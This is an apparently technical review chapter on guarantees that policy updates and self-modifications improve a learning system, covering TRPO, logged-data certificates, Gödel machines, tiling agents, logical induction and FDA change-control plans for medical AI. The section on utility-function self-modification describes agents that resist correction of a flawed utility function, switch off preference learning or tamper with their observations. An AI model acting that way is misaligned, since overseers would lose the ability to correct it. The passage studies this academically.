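Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" on simulated robots and Atari games, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* says that trust-region steps usually improve performance. Neither statement gives a failure rate. *Moments Matter* (2026) describes a way to measure one. The experimenter computes many updates to the same policy, each from a different random batch of data, then runs each updated policy to measure its average return. The share of updated policies with a lower average return than the original estimates the probability that a single update makes the policy worse.

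Other measurements are less direct. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) averages the worst drops from one evaluation to the next during training. This shows the size of the drops but not how many updates caused them, since many updates may separate two evaluations. In the paper's experiments, a standard algorithm performed better at first, but a more conservative update rule overtook it and had smaller short-term swings.

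*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measures how much the policy changes in deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates the value of each action and the agent mostly takes the best one. A single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training on the game Pong, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Much of this churn is evidently harmless, but the trust-region bound cannot certify it, because if the agent always takes its preferred action, a change in even one state gives $\alpha=1$.

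Li and colleagues found a case where clipping, a common safeguard, failed in language model training. Training pipelines often generate answers with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences between the two can change a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. PPO, a widely used successor to TRPO, clips the influence of individual tokens whose probability has changed too much. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, clipping increased the mismatch between the two programs and lowered the score. Discarding every answer that contained a badly mismatched token kept training stable.

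That remedy doesn't restore the guarantee by itself. The proof requires the divergence to stay within its limit in every context the model could reach, but the filter only checks the answers the model produced. If the divergence stays within the limit in all of those contexts, the filter discards nothing.

### Certificates from logged data

A developer may have records of what an old policy did but no safe way to try a new one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, estimate the new policy's performance by reweighting these records. If $R(h)$ is the total reward in a recorded run $h$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate from that run is

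$$R(h)\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

Runs that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get more weight. The weighted average is unbiased if the old policy had some chance of taking each action that the new one might take.

The weights can be very uneven. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability for ten steps, and the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. A run that takes the first action all ten times gets a weight of 357. Such runs would make up about 35% of the new policy's runs but only about one in 1,024 of the recorded runs, so a few hundred records may contain no example of the new policy's most common run.

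The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose a single candidate policy and the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance, so the choice doesn't bias the test. If the bound is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in use.

Thomas and colleagues tested their method with three kinds of confidence bound on Mountain Car, a standard control problem. With the strictest bound, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, the method never changed the policy after 50 recorded runs but found improvements with 900. With a bound based on resampling the data, which is only approximately valid, it found improvements with as few as 50. At $\delta=0.05$, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that passed were below the minimum. In the same paper's grid-world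 test, conservative policy iteration would have needed more runs than the whole experiment used to change the policy once.

Gaps in the data are more likely to block a good update than to let a bad one through. If the old policy never took some action, the reweighted records leave out the rewards that the new policy would earn by taking it. Since rescaled rewards cannot be negative, the estimate is too low. A changing environment is more dangerous, because old records may then overstate what the new policy will earn. Thomas and colleagues note that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change, and that the guarantees are only approximate in such cases.

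*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) also runs the procedure repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy. The minimum required performance stays at the estimated performance of the first policy, so a later policy can pass even if it is worse than its predecessor. The paper bounds the probability of any wrong acceptance in $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to $k\delta$, which for $\delta=0.05$ reaches 1 at 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing from then on (a later section covers error budgets). The version that the 2015 paper recommends in practice also reuses old test data, even though those data have influenced the choice of later candidates.

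Baseline bootstrapping, which Romain Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles coverage one action at a time. If the data contain too few examples of an action in some state, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action, but it can change the probabilities of the other actions to improve. Suppose that in one state the old policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the data contain 400, 80 and 3 examples of them. With a threshold of 50 examples, the new policy must leave the third action at 0.1, but it can put the remaining 0.9 on whichever of the other two looks better.

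With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. Raising the threshold reduces the allowed loss but also lets less of the policy change. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) presents a related method that, in certain settings, finds approximately the best policy within the part of the problem that the data cover, but cannot find better policies outside it.

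### Closer to every coherent model

The certificates so far all depend on rewards. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) prove in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* that a language model can improve without rewards by making its answers consistent. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to equivalent prompts, such as a question and its paraphrase. The update replaces the original model $\pi_0$ with the nearest coherent model $\hat\pi$. Distance is the expected value of a Bregman divergence $B$, such as the KL divergence or squared Euclidean distance.

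If the ideal model $\pi^*$ is coherent and belongs to the same convex set of allowed models, then

$$\mathbb E\,B(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\le\mathbb E\,B(\pi^*\|\pi_0)-\mathbb E\,B(\hat\pi\|\pi_0).$$

Improvement here means a smaller distance to the ideal model. When that distance is the KL divergence, the log loss (the average negative log probability assigned to the right answer) does not rise. Log loss is a reasonable measure of performance, but accuracy can fall while log loss improves.

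Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes", and users ask it in two equally common wordings. The original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for the first wording and 0.1 for the second. The nearest coherent model gives "yes" a probability of 0.29 for both.

| | Original model | Coherent model |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Average probability of the right answer | 0.35 | 0.29 |
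| Wordings where the right answer is the most likely | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The proof uses only the fact that $\pi^*$ lies in the set, so the inequality holds for every coherent model in the set, including one that always answers "no". In the example, the divergence from that model also falls, from 0.51 to 0.34. Coherence removes a disagreement between the two wordings but does not determine which of them was right.

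The update also works only once, because the nearest coherent model to a coherent model is the model itself. Further improvement requires a new kind of equivalence or new information. Ordinary fine-tuning may not find the projection the theorem describes, because the set of models a neural network can represent is generally not convex.

Mohri and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds when the ideal model is only approximately coherent, provided the divergence is suitably smooth and the ideal model's incoherence is small compared with the size of the update. Their general result for finite samples is weak because it guarantees improvement only if twice the size of the update exceeds the sum of the original distance to the ideal model and a sampling error. In the example, this would require 0.34 to exceed 1.41, so unlimited data would not help. A further result, which assumes strong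 convexity, avoids this problem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee more closely related to task performance. It studies a broader form of coherence, which favours answers that are easy to predict from one another, as judged by a pretrained model. It proves that optimising this coherence optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy when only some of the right answers are known. However, raising a lower bound doesn't guarantee that accuracy rises with each update.

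### Improving up to a poor policy

Suppose the courier's old policy takes the slow road, which is worth 0.5, and would turn the wrong way at the junction on the fast road. The best policy takes the fast road and turns right, which is worth 1. Switching to the fast road without correcting the turn lowers the result to 0, and correcting the turn without switching roads changes nothing, because the courier never reaches the junction. A mixture with a share $\alpha$ of the best policy changes performance by $\alpha^2-0.5\alpha$, which is negative for every $\alpha$ between 0 and one half. A rule that takes small steps and requires a certified gain therefore keeps the old policy, which achieves half the best possible value.

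Kakade and Langford describe a case where learning doesn't begin. An agent has to move along a row of 50 states to a goal, but two of its three actions take it further away. If it acts at random, it needs more than $10^{15}$ steps on average to reach the goal. Until then, all actions look equally good, so there is no candidate to certify. In another of their examples, exact gradient ascent with tiny steps keeps improving performance in a problem with two states. But the share of time the agent spends in the second state falls from 20% to as little as 0.00001%, so learning there almost stops and performance plateaus for a long time.

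Starting some runs elsewhere can remove the obstacle. If a tenth of the courier's practice runs start at the junction, correcting the turn produces a measurable gain, and the fast road then becomes the better choice. In general, suppose no policy has an average advantage above $\kappa$ over the states that the final policy visits in practice. Its shortfall from the optimal policy is then at most

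$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{d(s)},$$

where $d^*(s)$ is the share of time (discounted like the rewards) that the optimal policy spends in state $s$ when it starts where the agent will start in use, and $d(s)$ is the final policy's share in practice. If practice never reaches a state that the optimal policy needs, the ratio is infinite and the bound is empty.

Even with good coverage, $\kappa$ must be very small. With $\gamma=0.99$, a largest ratio of 10, and rewards and $J$ scaled as before, a shortfall of at most 0.02 requires $\kappa=0.00002$. Conservative policy iteration reaches this $\kappa$ with a tolerance of $\tau=0.00001$, for which the bound allows up to 720 billion updates.

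Some algorithms find the missing states themselves. One is PC-PG, discussed by Zanette, Cheng and Agarwal (2021), which provably finds near-optimal policies if the problem is approximately linear. They note that such methods learn slowly because the small updates take many rounds, each needing fresh data. Requiring a guarantee for every step in use also limits exploration, as stage-wise constraints do for bandits.

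Traps like the courier's may be uncommon in problems not designed to contain them. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) tested ordinary policy gradient updates on randomly generated problems and found them fairly reliable. Late in training, performance in the worst tenth of runs levelled off at about 0.99 on a normalised scale. Updates that gave more weight to rarely visited states did better.

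## Accepting self-modifications by proof or by track record

A rule that requires every update to improve current performance can block changes that pay off only later, as it did for the courier. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two ways for a self-modifying system to judge a change by everything that follows from it. The Gödel machine must prove that a change is useful before making it. The success-story algorithm makes the change and undoes it if the rate of reward hasn't increased since.

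### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it.

The designer supplies the searcher with axioms about:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of memory
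- rewards and the costs of computation
- the environment, as far as the designer knows it
- arithmetic and probability
- the initial contents of memory, including the program's own code
- the utility function $u$, usually the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life.

A rewrite then takes four steps.

1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what the machine observes in its own memory, so they cannot insert an invalid step.
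2. One of these programs also writes a candidate, which is code that would carry out a rewrite.
3. A checking routine accepts the candidate only if the last line of the proof is a target theorem of the form
$$u(\text{run the candidate at time }t_1)>u(\text{keep the present program at time }t_1).$$
4. At time $t_1$, which allows for the time the check takes, the machine hands control to the candidate. The candidate may replace all of the software, including the searcher and the checking routine.

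Keeping the present program means continuing the search, so the right-hand side includes the value of any rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 rounds left and earns 1 per round, and the axioms imply that in 100 rounds it will find a rewrite that earns 2 per round. Keeping the present program is then worth $100+1{,}800=1{,}900$. A candidate that earns 1.2 per round but deletes the searcher is worth 1,200, so it fails the test. A candidate that earns the same amount but leaves the searcher running as before is worth $120+1{,}800=1{,}920$, so it passes.

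By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem (Theorem 4.1), if the axioms are consistent, running any accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative. The proof mostly spells out what the target theorem already contains. This is a per-step guarantee, but the Gödel machine compares the expected total reward for the rest of the run if version $s$ takes over now, including the effects of all later rewrites. Most acceptance rules compare only $J(s)$, the expected score of $s$ as it stands.

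A rewrite can therefore pass even if it lowers rewards at first. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine that runs for 100 years spends ten of them building faster hardware. If it gets a reward of 1 per year without the new hardware, but nothing while building it and 1.5 per year afterwards, building it raises the total reward from 100 to 135. A test on only the first ten years would reject the change.

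"Globally optimal" still overstates the result, because the comparison covers only alternatives that this searcher would find in the time left. A much better program may exist that it would never reach. The guarantee also applies only when the machine proves a target theorem. If it never does, it runs its initial solver for its whole lifetime and loses the time it spends searching. The result does not imply a regret bound or convergence.

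### When the proof is not enough

A Gödel machine's axioms can be consistent but false. If they describe its environment wrongly, the machine can make a harmful rewrite and may not be able to recover, much as an adaptive controller can fail on a plant that its stability proof doesn't cover. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time if the best strategy is to repeat one simple action forever. If the axioms wrongly imply that this strategy is best, the machine may delete the searcher it would need to correct the mistake.

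The usual target theorem also concerns expected reward. If a rewrite has a 90% chance of adding 10 to the total and a 10% chance of subtracting 50, its expected gain is 4, so the machine accepts it. Schmidhuber's framework allows a designer who can't tolerate the loss to choose a utility function based on the worst case, but the machine will then accept fewer rewrites.

Some useful rewrites have no proof. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include target theorems. Rice's theorem adds that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of programs and that many practical improvements are easy to prove. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a negligible switching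 time, whatever the exact utilities are. He also argues that people "cannot do much either" when no proof exists. This argument is less convincing, because engineers routinely adopt changes because they did well in tests. Later sections cover statistical tests that replace the proof, and the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines, which rely on measured performance.

Search time is another obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time equal to its probability under a fixed distribution. If a program with probability $P$ writes the proof in $f$ steps, the search takes on the order of $f/P$ steps. This is the best possible order of growth, because $P$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But with 32 equally likely instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of $32^{-20}$, and the search takes about $10^{30}$ times as long as the program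 itself. The optimality theorem holds for any initial searcher, so a designer can start with a better one.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

A system that relies on proofs also has to decide whether to trust the proofs its next version produces. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

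Suppose an agent acts only after proving in a theory $T$ that the action is safe. It would like to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent cannot work out in advance everything its successor will do, so it needs a general argument. For every action $b$, it has to prove in $T$ that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } b \text{ is safe, then } b \text{ is safe.}$$

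Löb's theorem (1955) makes this impossible. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. The agent's general argument would therefore let $T$ prove that every action is safe, including actions it can prove to be fatal. A consistent theory cannot do this. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let each theory $T_k$ consist of $T_{k-1}$ and an extra axiom that the safety proofs of $T_{k-1}$ are correct. An agent that uses $T_5$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$, and so on. Each handover is justified, but after five of them the current version has only $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor in this way.

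The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too, even in Schmidhuber's easy case of speeding up a subroutine of the proof searcher. A faster searcher finds rewrites sooner, which helps only if the rewrites are good. An observer who assumes that the axioms are true can conclude that the rewrites are good, but the machine cannot prove in general that its own proofs are correct.

Getting around the obstacle carelessly leads to a different failure. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that simple approaches in one logical model either reject obviously safe rewrites or let an agent put off an important task forever. The second failure is the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at least once, with no deadline, and each day it can press the button or leave the task to the next version.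 If it trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. It therefore waits, and so does every later version, so no version ever presses the button even though every handover passes its test. A known deadline would prevent this, because the last version couldn't pass the task on.

### Trust that holds in the limit

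*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. An agent may be able to trust its future beliefs if it settles for high probability instead of proof.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes longer. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

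Let $P_n(\varphi)$ be the inductor's probability for a statement $\varphi$ on day $n$, and let $f(n)$ be a later day. The self-trust theorem states, roughly, that

$$P_n\big(\varphi\;\big|\;P_{f(n)}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ allows a shortfall that vanishes as $n$ grows. Suppose the inductor now gives $\varphi$ a probability of 0.3, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it will later give $\varphi$ more than 0.95. It should then give a probability of at least 0.19 to the combination of $\varphi$ being true and this change of belief happening, apart from the vanishing error.

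The exact theorem is slightly weaker because a statement can refer to the inductor's own later beliefs. Consider a statement that is true exactly when the inductor's later probability for it is below 0.5. If that probability is 0.5 or more, the statement is false, so trusting the later belief would be a mistake. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the current beliefs only limited-precision access to the later ones.

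A logical inductor also learns to assign high probability to the consistency of the axioms it reasons about, but only for proofs of limited length. For any computable function $f$, the probability it assigns to the axioms yielding no contradiction within $f(n)$ symbols approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The probability it assigns to them never yielding a contradiction stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit.

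None of this guarantees that the beliefs are reasonable on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days, so its beliefs could be arbitrary for the first million days. They acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and that the algorithm is impractical. The algorithm also doesn't choose actions, and the theorem covers only its own later beliefs, not those of a program that replaces it.

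Demski and colleagues sketch results for agents that do choose actions. These agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face. One version of the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

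Another version makes one decision at a time, so it also needs the assumption that its decisions are coordinated. Suppose an agent makes the same choice twice, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability above two thirds to its other choice being red, it presses red, even though pressing green both times would earn the most. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that rules out such cases "bold and unjustifiable".

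### Which utility function judges the change

An agent that can change its utility function needs some utility function with which to judge the change. *Gödel Machines* uses the old one, so the machine can adopt a new utility function or target theorem only if the change is an improvement according to the old ones.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse what happens under other rules. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it replace its utility function with one that is always 1. Suppose good play earns 0.02 per move on average, the discount factor is 0.99, and after the replacement the agent stops trying to win and earns no further rewards. Three kinds of agent value the options as follows.

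| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the old function | Replace it after this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have | 2 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By the current function, assuming its behaviour won't change | 2 | 2 |
| Realistic | By the current function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 2 | 0.02 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the change. The hedonistic agent makes it. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its utility function or damage itself by accident.

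Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Adopting a policy that would act badly after some possible observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent would not do it. The same argument applies to each later change. As with the Gödel machine, the per-step claim extends to the whole run because each decision takes the entire future into account.

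The theorem assumes that the agent knows the effects of every modification and starts with an exactly optimal policy. It covers only situations that actually arise. It does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to receive false reports of victory, because tampering changes the agent's observations but leaves its utility function unchanged.

Preserving the original utility function can be a problem. If the designers made a mistake in it, the agent will resist correction. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to switch that learning off. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility. This change would look like an improvement given the agent's beliefs, but the agent would lose the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy.

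### Undoing changes that don't pay off

The success-story algorithm needs no axioms or proofs. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, treat learning as an action like any other, which takes time and may change the policy. Before each change, the system saves the old values on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entries first. The stack also contains checkpoints, which record the time $t$ and the total reward so far, $R(t)$. From time to time, the system runs a check:

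1. It compares the average reward per time step since the latest checkpoint with the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start if there is none.
2. If the average since the latest checkpoint is higher, the system keeps its changes and adds a checkpoint for the present.
3. Otherwise, it undoes all changes since the latest checkpoint, removes that checkpoint and returns to step 1. If no checkpoint is left, it adds one for the present and stops.

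After a check at time $t$, the surviving earlier checkpoints $t_1<\dots<t_k$ satisfy

$$\frac{R(t)}{t}<\frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1}<\dots<\frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}.$$

For example, suppose the system runs a check at time 100, when its total reward is 50. Its earlier checkpoints were at time 40, when the total was 14, and time 80, when it was 40.

| Period | Reward | Time steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
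| Since the start | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Since time 40 | 36 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Since time 80 | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |

The rate since time 80 is below the rate since time 40, so the system undoes the changes made after time 80. The rate since time 40 is above the rate since the start, so it keeps the earlier changes. The system then adds a checkpoint at time 100.

Comparing only the two latest checkpoints is enough because earlier checks have already ordered the rest. In effect, each stretch between surviving checkpoints must have a higher reward rate than the stretch before it. Here the rate was 0.35 up to time 40, 0.65 from 40 to 80 and 0.5 after that, so the last stretch did not meet this condition.

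Rewards have come in faster since a surviving change was made, but the change need not be the cause. If the tasks became easier after time 40, so that the old policy would have earned 0.8 per step, the change would be harmful and still survive. A useful change can also be undone. If the tasks become harder and rewards drop to 0.1 per step from time 100 on, the rate since time 40 falls to 0.35 by time 160. A check then undoes the change, even if the old policy would do worse on the harder tasks.

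Changes can also survive by luck. Suppose no change has any effect, checks are evenly spaced, and the rewards between checks are independent random amounts from the same continuous distribution. After $n$ checks, an average of $\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$ earlier checkpoints survive, or about 6.5 after 1,000 checks. The algorithm removes more than 99% of the checkpoints, but each one that remains marks the start of an apparent success.

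The system can also learn when to run checks. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, describes this as a way to wait until the reward statistics are reliable. This control over timing also lets a policy postpone its own evaluation, though time spent without reward counts against it at the next check.

Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee ever-increasing rewards or the best policy in every environment. A system that never changes its policy satisfies the chain of inequalities trivially. The algorithm adds a way to correct mistakes without a model of the environment. A Gödel machine has no comparable step for undoing a rewrite whose results are worse than expected.

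### The 1997 experiments

One experiment used a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The system had to find four goals at first, then five, six and seven, with ten rounds at each level. Its learning method, adaptive Levin search, tested programs made of simple movement instructions. When a program reached a goal, the method made that program's instructions more likely in later searches.

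Schmidhuber and colleagues ran this method with and without the success-story algorithm, each at its best learning rate. They also compared carrying the learned probabilities over to the next level with resetting them.

| | Without the success-story algorithm | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps, probabilities carried over | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |
| Total steps, probabilities reset at each level | 1,670,000 | 1,050,000 |
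| Changes in force at the end, carried over | 996 | 63 |
| Changes in force at the end, reset | 377 | 61 |

The largest benefit came at the third level. Changes based on the shortest program for the fifth goal had made the search too specialised to find the sixth goal quickly. When too much time passed without new rewards, the algorithm undid some of these changes, and the search for the sixth goal became faster. With probabilities carried over, the first round at this level took 85,000 steps instead of 192,000. The changes had followed a real success, so they would have passed a test on the fifth goal alone.

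The success-story algorithm also made the choice of learning rate less important. With it, the system found all the goals at every learning rate tested, from 0.01 to 0.95. When the system carried its probabilities over without the algorithm, only low rates worked. But a faster run overall did not mean the best final policy. With the algorithm, the last rounds at the four levels took a total of 9,920 steps when the system carried its probabilities over and 6,230 when it reset them.

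In another experiment, the system could change its own learning method. Its policy gave the probability of each instruction in a simple programming language, and one of those instructions increased the probabilities of others. By running that instruction, the system could change how often it would modify itself later. It had to compute a series of functions, starting with $x+y$ and ending with $(x+y-z)^8$, and received a reward of 1 for each answer within 0.0001 of the correct one.

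After about 100 million trials, the system computed the last function almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about $10^{17}$ trials. The system had modified itself about 500,000 times, and about 200 of those changes were still in force. It greatly increased the rate of self-modification early on and reduced it near the end, when it had little left to learn. The comparison with random search does not isolate the effect of undoing changes, because the system also benefited from practising on easier functions first.

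Two further experiments involved several learning agents. In one, two agents had to find keys and open doors for each other to reach a goal. Across four simulations, the average trial became 60 times shorter over 130,000 trials. In the other, three agents hunted one another, each gaining 1 for a catch and losing 1 when caught. Their stacks tended to keep growing, which Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute to better and better strategies. Stack growth alone is weak evidence of that, because the average number of surviving checkpoints also grows when rewards are pure noise.

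## Testing every update when there are many

A change with no effect can survive by luck, as the success-story algorithm's checkpoints do when rewards are pure noise. A statistical test limits this risk for a single update. At the 5% level, an update that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a system that keeps proposing updates gives luck many chances. If it tests forty useless updates on independent data, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

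$$1-0.95^{40}\approx0.87,$$

and two pass on average. Each test has exactly the error rate it promises.

If the developer knows there will be forty tests, each can run at the level $0.05/40=0.125\%$. The chance of any wrong acceptance is then at most 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. (Repeated high-confidence policy improvement lacks this protection because every round uses the full $\delta$.) An error budget extends this idea to runs of unknown length.

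Stricter levels don't solve a second problem, in which a sequence of updates makes the system worse although every test gives the right answer.

### Small losses that add up

This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, which may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than the current one.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* studies diagnostic models using two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model identifies, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. A candidate is acceptable compared with another model if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

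Suppose the first model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 79%. The second has a sensitivity of 76.5% and a specificity of 80.25%, so it is acceptable. The third scores 77.75% on both measures, which is acceptable compared with the second model but worse than the first on both.

In the paper, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated six approval policies, with 50 runs for each setting. In one setting the proposed models declined steadily, as in the example. In another they improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, each proposal was 4 points better than the model in use. The table gives the average sensitivity in percent. The results for specificity are nearly the same.

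| Policy | What a candidate must pass | Steady decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Fast improvement, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |
| Blind | Nothing | – | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Baseline | Comparison with the first model | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Reset | Comparison with the latest approved model | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| BAC | Comparison with every approved model, within an error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
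| BABR | As BAC, but proven improvements add to the budget | 77.7 | 79.9 | 75.7 |

Under steady decline, the Reset policy approved about nine updates and lost 7 points. BAC usually approved one update and then stopped, because the next candidate was worse than the first model on both measures. The Baseline policy did well here but poorly when performance rose and fell, because once the models had improved, a much worse candidate could still pass a comparison with the first model.

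Reset was slightly better than BAC in the other two settings, so comparing only with the latest model isn't always a mistake. But nobody knows in advance which setting applies. BAC was never much worse, and its biggest drawback was slower approval when every proposal was good.

BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. If the limit covered all time steps together, later tests would get less and less of the allowed error, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death". The window avoids this by making the error allowance used by old tests available again, but the guarantee is weaker because it allows an expected two or three bad approvals over 200 steps. The paper therefore suggests that experts could review the system thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

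BABR adds to its budget only when a model proves better than the last benchmark. If it rewarded every approval instead, a manufacturer could collect approvals without improving anything by alternating between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other.

### When the patients change

These error limits assume that the patient population stays much the same. In one simulation, the proposed models were worse on average but looked better at certain times. BAC ended that simulation with a sensitivity of 63%, while never updating ended with 77%.

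*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the fixed policy with one that learns how cautious to be. The policy runs many approval strategies side by side and shifts weight towards those with low losses, much as ADER does with step sizes. The deployed system can also abstain, for a fixed penalty, and leave the case to a doctor.

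The guarantee requires the population to change gradually, in the sense that any model's current expected loss differs from its average over recent periods by at most a known amount. The system's average expected loss then stays below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin, whatever models the developer proposes. Ordinary regret bounds don't ensure this, because they compare the system with the best sequence of models, which may itself be poor.

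This is a long-run guarantee, however. If abstaining counts as a loss of 0.2 and the margin is 0.05, the average loss can be up to 0.25. That limit alone would allow five periods out of 100 to have a loss of 1, if the other 95 each had a loss of 0.2. The method also needs the true diagnosis for every monitored patient, which hospitals often don't have.

### What the FDA asks of updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical software that changes after approval. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan that the manufacturer submits with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether they do (Brown and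 Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

The plan has three parts. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), lists them as a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and validating the modifications, and an assessment of their impact. These are all recommendations, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

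For each update, the protocol sets out the study design, statistical tests and acceptance thresholds, according to the consultancy StarFish Medical. The impact assessment covers the updates' cumulative effect. Under the draft guidance, quoted by the law firm Sidley (2023), it should address how one modification affects another and "the collective impact of implementing all modifications". Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the required parts of a plan hardly changed between the draft and final guidance. Manufacturers should also compare modified versions with the original device, according to the FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*.

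The guidance therefore addresses bio-creep, but an assessment written in advance is not a statistical guarantee. Comparing each version with the original resembles the Baseline policy, which keeps a device from falling far below its starting point but can let it lose later gains. Forty updates that each pass a 5% test could also satisfy such a plan unless the manufacturer builds an error budget into the protocol. Adding one would be fairly easy because the plan lists the intended changes beforehand.

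Regulators are still extending these rules. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, in 2026 an international forum of device regulators issued guidance on such plans for software. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with questions about evaluation before approval and monitoring afterwards.

### An error budget for the whole run

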